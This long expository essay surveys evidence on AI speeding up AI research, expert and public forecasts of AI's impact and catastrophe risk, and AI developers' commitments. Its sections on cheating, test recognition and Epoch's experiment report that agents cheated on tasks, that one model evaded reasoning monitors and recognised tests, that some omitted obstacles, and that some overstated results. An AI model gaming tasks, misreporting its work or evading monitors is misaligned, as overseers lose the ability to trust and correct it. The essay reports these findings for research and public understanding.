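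Agents that succeed on 46% of tasks are far from automating research. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and nobody fixes the failures, it succeeds about 2% of the time. At 79% per task, it succeeds about 31% of the time. The agents are already valuable to researchers because, in practice, researchers do fix the failures. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

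OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, they said people had come up with them. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

How much AI speeds up research matters more than how much of the work it does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating this speedup at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

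However, the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

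The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have helped much. The likely cause was a new kind of training that taught models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which could be the same one-time gain arriving later. On this view, the pace of progress doubled once at each company, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly about 2026.

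### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. If the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is four. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. Nine months at the new rate reduce loss as much as five years at the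 old one. Progress would normally slow down, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

AI's help with research is one possible cause. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was mostly catching up, because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated ideas at once. That would make the old rate unusually low and the new one look more impressive. Ord suspects the curve's shape may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI says the sample of code was small.

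Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that freely downloadable models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best such models do overall.

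So progress can be rapid while loss is flat, and a steep fall in loss doesn't mean that ability is rising seven times as fast. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If they are right, a slowdown in pretraining would provide only limited reassurance.

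### Can AI invent a new training method?

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested AI's ability to come up with research ideas by itself. It gave models computing power and asked them to find a better way to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a recent human invention that lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. The two main models had never seen the invention.

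OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2%, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of inventiveness.

The test is demanding because Epoch AI chose an idea that had already worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would not have found it either, and nobody publishes a list of their failures. The test also covers only one invention, and a model that fails to find it might still find others, especially if a company runs thousands of copies and needs only one to succeed.

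The measurements of pace conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks that people had already chosen and defined. Pretraining loss reflects everything that went into a model, including human ideas and additional chips. Epoch AI's models had to find the idea themselves. AI could therefore do most of the work in AI research while people still supplied most of the good ideas. Progress would be faster than before, but the supply of ideas would limit it. Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to remove that limit too, so one of the more important details in OpenAI's study is its report that Codex contributed insights to GPT-6.2 Astra.

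A fixed supply of chips could also limit a software intelligence explosion, because some improvements in training help a lot only when the model is very large. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones four times as efficient. AI researchers who could not get more chips would gain less from such improvements. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, but says companies would have to publish more data to settle the question.

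METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. People may therefore have the weakest evidence about these abilities when they most need it.

### Cheating and recognizing tests

Faster progress is less dangerous if AI systems reliably do what people intend. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents in 25 scenarios on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

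| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ by a factor of almost eight between two models from the same company, so frequent cheating is avoidable in advanced AI. But even the lowest rate matters over many tasks. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Rates in ordinary use could be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

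AI models were already cheating on tests in 2025, when METR used another AI system to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found many cases, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). This method works only if a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and that it showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Mowshowitz quotes both findings from the model's system card, OpenAI's description of its safety tests, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

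A low rate of bad behavior in tests can be meaningless if the model recognizes the tests. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but cheats 10% of the time when it thinks the task is real. Testers would measure a cheating rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate in real use. Tests can also overstate bad behavior, because a model that thinks a scenario is a game may do things it would not do to real people.

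### Does good behavior carry over?

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behavior in training to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

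Training directly on cases that resembled the test was less useful because it improved the model's score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. The result is encouraging because it suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior can work better than drilling it on examples, which gives developers something specific to try.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, which showed that good behavior can carry over, but not that it usually does. Lindsey's team has had more success with tools that translate a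 model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors that draw on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Newer models have improved in some ways and got worse in others. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the problem. Failing to report even a minor obstacle matters because people who supervise AI depend on it to tell them when something has gone wrong.

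None of these tests gives a probability of catastrophe. To cause one, an AI system would have to misbehave far more seriously than by cheating on a task, get past the safeguards, and do damage that people could not stop or repair. Nobody has measured how likely those three further conditions are. If a model cheats in 4% of runs, the risk per run is about one in 25,000 if each condition has a one-in-ten chance, and one in 25 billion if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Multiplying by the number of runs would not give a reliable total either, because millions of copies of one model share the same flaws and could all fail together.

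Companies have so far described the danger mostly in words. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report's claims about the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too vaguely worded to show much about the risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

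## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from tests of current systems or measure AI's place in history in advance, so researchers have asked people to estimate both. Most surveys cover when AI will reach some level of ability, or how dangerous it will be. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also covers how AI will rank beside earlier technologies, so it comes closest to a direct poll on the claims of OpenAI and Pichai.

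### AI on the Technological Richter Scale

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began LEAP, a survey panel on AI, in 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys, as do about 60 superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions.

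One question uses the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. In April and May 2026, panelists estimated how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040. The average answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

| Level | Silver's description | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
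|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Technology of the decade (level 7) | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The first row is what remains after subtracting the other three from 100%.

On average, experts give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, and a 35% chance that it will matter more. They therefore consider the outcome Pichai described quite possible but less likely than not. Even reaching level 8 by 2040 would be fast, because that is only 18 years after ChatGPT's release, and electricity took about 40 years to give American growth its main boost.

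The average level is about 8 for both groups, but that average can hide most of the stakes. Each step on the earthquake scale means ten times as much ground movement. If each step on Silver's scale also meant ten times as much effect on society, level 10 would account for about 80% of AI's expected effect, even though experts give it a probability of only 11%. That share depends on the assumed factor of ten, and nobody has a way to measure the right factor.

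Forecasts have risen since the first survey in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both surveys, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' views changed most, and the level they most often chose as likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. Across all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level, but 11% lowered it by that much. The institute's next two surveys covered risks and benefits instead, so these rankings predate the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

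### When AGI might arrive, and what it would do to growth

Under LEAP's demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree such a system existed. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it did, was 2050.

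That date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%), and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. Yet the average expert gives AI a 35% chance of ranking with agriculture or higher by 2040. The comparison is rough because it mixes medians and averages, but it suggests that many experts think AI could have an enormous effect without meeting this definition of AGI.

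Economic forecasts are more moderate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI experts and forecasters about the United States. Their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year. With rapid AI progress, experts expected growth of around 4% and a fall in the share of adults in the labor force from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

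An economy growing at 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. That would be a remarkable change for a rich country, but it is far below the 30% growth in models of explosive growth. Growth of 4% fits a technology like electricity much better than one like agriculture, so people who place AI at level 9 or 10 either expect more growth than the median forecaster or are thinking of effects that GDP would not measure.

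### Whether the effect would be good

Silver's scale measures the size of an effect, not whether it is good or bad. An AI that cured most diseases and an AI that killed most people could both reach level 10. The institute therefore asked separately whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% forecast a positive effect, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public.

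Opinions also varied by area of life. Nearly three-quarters of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The public agreed about relationships but was much more doubtful than the experts about AI's other effects.

The institute asked about particular dangers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and about benefits in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Panelists considered one world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe, for this purpose, kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's forecasts were:

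| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts' 10% for the rapid world and Ord's similar estimate of existential risk from AI describe different events. The experts' figure includes the loss of a tenth of humanity, which Ord's leaves out because humanity could recover. Only Ord's figure includes a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies.

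Rapid progress raises the chance of catastrophe by 2100 by eight percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, that is at least 64 million expected deaths. Rapid progress would also prevent 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases, which would save about 57 million lives if it continued from 2050 to 2100. If most of the world's people gained ten extra years of life, that would be worth far more than either the lives lost or the lives saved. The high value of longer life is also why Jones found that medical progress justifies much more risk than wealth does. But many panelists doubted that the gains would be shared widely. They also expected people's average rating of their own lives, now 5.44 out of 10, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 however fast AI advances.

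The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

### What AI researchers have said

Before LEAP, the best-known figures came from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Most researchers were not confident that the outcome of superhuman AI would be good or that it would be bad. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

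In a survey, researchers gave a median 5% chance of AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that newspapers reported the median as the chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the question was broader.

Critics suspected that the result depended on the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the survey asked about outcomes of this kind in four ways, and that three of the medians were 5% and the other was 10%. These medians are close, but the 10% came from a question about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and a specific cause cannot be more likely than all causes together. Different people answered the specific and general questions, so no individual gave inconsistent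 answers, but mentioning loss of control seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

The wording of the question affected dates far more. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was when every occupation could be fully automated, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap means neither deserves much trust.

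O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities because they think it treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. Asked to compare AI's benefits and risks, 87% thought the benefits were at least as large.

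A researcher can consistently put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about misinformation, which is already here. It is still odd, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Either people's worries do not follow expected losses, or many of those who wrote "5%" meant something closer to "I can't rule it out".

Opinion may have shifted since then. More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. The question was about policy, so the answers don't show whether the researchers' estimates of the danger have changed.

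### What the public wants

The American public expects less from AI than experts do, and is more eager to slow it down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were hopeful about science but worried about jobs.

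LEAP's public panelists rank AI lower than experts do and consider a deadly AI accident less likely (35% by 2050, against the experts' 62%). People can still want a technology to slow down even if they don't expect it to change history. For example, a truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving truck is just as badly off if the technology ranks only at level 7.

Experts may also view AI more favorably than the public does because they chose to work on it and stand to gain from it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Knowing more about what AI can do does not make experts better judges of who will benefit from it.

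### Who answers, and what they are asked

Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on developments in AI. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, organizers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 extinction question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who already fear AI are more likely to attend such an event. Similarly, most of the officials and specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect AGI-like systems within a few years, while LEAP's median expert expects them decades later.

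Surveys of researchers have a milder form of this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 people, of whom only 7.6% responded. If people with strong views about AI are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how common those views are, and nobody can tell from the replies alone by how much. LEAP avoids some of this by following a chosen panel over time, but someone still had to decide who counted as an expert.

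LEAP has also had trouble with a question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panelists had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. An expert who gave rapid progress no chance, but expected 23% of colleagues to choose it, would still have answered 23%. Readers noticed, and the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. A blogger called titotal later published a detailed explanation of the error.

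The mistake does not affect the catastrophe forecasts, which assume rapid progress. But it rules out the most obvious way of combining them into a single risk estimate, because that would require the probability of rapid progress.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, compared forecasts from 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic.

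Many of the misses were large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

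Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record therefore supports both people who expected AI's abilities to rise quickly and people who expected the economy to respond slowly. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress, but most of the panel underestimated it by more.

The misses on Todd's list are also closer to one big surprise than to a dozen separate failures. AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected it to end would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and revenue at once. By the end of 2025, Todd had adjusted and was forecasting more accurately.

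### Why a good record may not carry over to catastrophe

A forecaster who predicts a test score can extend the trend from last year's scores and find out within months whether the prediction was right. An AI catastrophe is harder to forecast because there are no earlier cases to count, it may be decades away, and it depends on how governments and companies react. Skill at predicting test scores is some evidence of good general judgment, but it gives forecasters no practice at predicting catastrophes.

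Scoring forecasts against outcomes cannot help much either. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.08%, the experts' median figures for rapid and slow progress. The first person then gives a 99% chance of no catastrophe, and the second gives 99.92%. If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, the result favors the second person's forecast by a factor of about 1.01, which is almost no evidence, even though their estimates of the danger differ more than twelvefold.

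Conditional forecasts are harder still. Only one of LEAP's scenarios can happen, so nobody will ever score the forecasts for the others. Panelists may also blame rapid progress for danger that has another cause. If rapid progress is more likely when companies are reckless, some of the extra danger in the rapid-progress scenario comes from the recklessness and would remain if progress slowed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI systems now forecast ordinary events as well as the best people do, but that researchers still have to learn how far this ability extends to unusual questions such as these. Even ordinary forecasts are unevenly calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million forecasts, events happened about as often as predicted overall, but forecasts in some highly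 consequential areas were consistently too high or too low.

People who underestimated the pace of AI progress have some reason to raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who accepts the experts' figures for the risk by 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and who thinks in 2025 that slow progress is three times as likely, would put the overall risk at 4%. If the following year's surprises reverse those odds, the estimate rises to 8%, even though the person still thinks each scenario is as dangerous as before.

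They might also have underestimated how fast governments would respond, which would bring the estimate back down. LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.

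## What developers say and do

Developers of advanced AI know more about their unreleased systems than any outside forecaster, but many also own shares in the companies that sell those systems and could profit from what they say. Their statements are most credible when they go against the developers' interests or are easy to check.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

In its 2023 essay, OpenAI promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". It planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people could find the faults while the stakes were still fairly low and governments would have time to write rules. It wanted to avoid building AGI in isolation and then having only one chance to get it right.

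Two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, had earlier argued in *The OpenAI Mission* (2019) that powerful systems are hard to change once people depend on them, as the long struggle to secure the internet had shown. They concluded that developers should deal with AGI's risks before creating it. Releasing a weak chatbot early is a good way to find its faults, but it may reveal little about a far more capable successor.

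Gradual release also requires gradual progress. OpenAI expected that even a slow transition to superintelligence would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages", when AI speeds up its own improvement. If a company releases a model every three months and the final stage lasts six months, the public gets about two chances to learn from experience. OpenAI said the leading developers should respond by slowing down together at critical moments. It also promised to change its plans if releasing models became too dangerous, but it gave no test for when that would be.

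Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Doing so might protect the public from misuse, but it would end the gradual adjustment that OpenAI wanted, because people would be getting used to systems well behind the ones changing AI research.

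### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's essay contained several commitments that outsiders can check. OpenAI wrote that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It limited its investors' returns to reduce its incentive to take catastrophic risks for profit. A nonprofit governed the company and could overrule its commercial interests.

OpenAI has kept the commitment on audits only in part. METR and other outside groups, including government institutes, have tested some of its models before release. But these tests depend largely on OpenAI's cooperation, and the testers cannot block a release. Such tests are useful for finding problems, but they protect the public much less than audits a company must pass before release.

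OpenAI no longer limits its investors' returns. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps was to go to its nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The change matters most if AI succeeds on the scale that OpenAI hopes for, because most of an almost unlimited profit would now go to other shareholders instead of nearly all of it going to the nonprofit.

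The nonprofit still has formal control of OpenAI because it appoints the company's directors. The only major test of that control came in November 2023, nine months after the essay, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The episode shows that a board's legal right to overrule a company gives it little power if the staff and investors can take the company's value elsewhere. But the dispute was mainly about the directors' trust in Altman, so it doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

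OpenAI also cited a clause in its charter about helping other organizations with safety instead of racing them late in AGI development. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help, and a company can almost always find a reason to think its rival is not.

### Access for everyone

By 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on who would get to use AI. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where it gradually replaced hauling water and washing clothes by hand. They write that Americans' average income had risen by "about 50% or so" by the end of the century, which must be a mistake, since output per person had more than quadrupled.

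Their three goals are to build an automated AI researcher, speed up economic growth, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They think the world is safer when many people hold power than when a few companies or governments do. They do not mention capped returns, the nonprofit or audits. They want an international organization that could slow frontier development when safety work falls behind, which goes further than most governments have.

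In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that wide access to AI makes misuse easier (Amodei, 2026). Mass murder by plague requires desire and skill, and few people have both, because someone with a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a lot to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise. An AI system that could guide anyone through the work would remove the need for that expertise.

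Suppose one person in a million would release a plague if they could, and one in 10,000 has the skill. If willingness and skill were unrelated, about 0.8 people in a world of eight billion would have both. The number would be lower if skilled people were less likely to be willing. If everyone had the skill, 8,000 people would have both, and safeguards that stopped 99.9% of them would still leave eight.

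Altman and Pachocki's answer is "resilience". They argue that cars became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, driving licenses and crash tests. But most of those measures came after many thousands of separate crashes that each killed a few people. Societies can learn from accidents this way only if they can recover from each one.

Access is also different from ownership. Everyone can use a search engine, but its profits go to shareholders. Amodei points out that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, or roughly $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion in early 2026. He can imagine AI and chip companies worth $30 trillion, and personal fortunes in the trillions. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries that people whose work the economy no longer needs will lose their political influence. A personal AGI would be useful to them, but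 it would not restore their influence if a few companies owned the data centers it ran on.

OpenAI's goals may also conflict with each other. Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", partly because it would be dangerous. Yet their first goal is to automate AI research, the work that determines how fast AI improves. They argue that alignment is too hard for people to solve without AI's help. That is plausible, but an automated researcher could also make AI more powerful, and the company would have to keep deciding how to divide the researcher's time between the two.

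Altman's own plans contain a similar tension. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he proposed solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. A few months later he announced that he wanted a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. This would cost about $2.1 trillion a year, or roughly 7% of US GDP, at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt. Data centers take years to build, so a company has some reason to start before the safety research is done. But once it has spent trillions of dollars, waiting for that research becomes extremely expensive.

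### What Amodei and Hassabis hope for

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) is the most specific forecast of AI's benefits from the head of a leading AI company. It is about "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

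Amodei, who trained as a biologist, argues that a tiny number of discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. Scientists make about one such discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks many could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. If skill is what limits such discoveries, millions of skilled AIs could make them at least ten times as often, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years.

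He does not expect progress to be 100 times as fast, because cells grow at their own speed and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He thinks clinical trials are also slow, mostly because today's drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect any effect. When a treatment works very well, approval can be quick. Regulators authorized the first mRNA vaccines against the coronavirus in about nine months.

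He derives a list of results from this: prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to produce the list.

Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and the 95% cut he forecasts from AI would take almost 150 years. His forecast for lifespan is shakier. The last doubling of lifespan came largely from saving children, but another would require slowing aging, which nobody has done in people.

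In 2024, Amodei's five-to-ten-year forecast started from the arrival of powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which suggests he thinks powerful AI has arrived or is very close. The newer forecast runs to 2036, so no one can fully judge it until about then.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that AI's effect would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and perhaps ten times faster. Taken literally, this means about 100 times as much change per year. If the pause in British wage growth that Allen describes were shortened by the same factor, it would last six years instead of 60, and fewer people would spend their whole working lives in it. But workers would have only six years to retrain, organize and change the law, and the disruption would be ten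 times as large.

### The argument for building it anyway

Amodei's 2026 essay on the dangers of advanced AI, which he likens to a country of geniuses, lists five risks. The AI might pursue goals of its own, help terrorists, help a government or company seize power, wreck the labor market just by being so productive, or change the world too quickly in ways nobody foresaw. He thinks a competent security official would have to call such a country perhaps the most serious national security threat ever.

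He rejects the view that AI will inevitably try to take over, because he thinks its supporters mistake a neat theory for proof. In his experience, AI models behave more like characters with a mixture of humanlike motives than like machines with a single goal. That makes disaster less certain but harder to predict, since a model could become destructive for a strange reason that no theory covers. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

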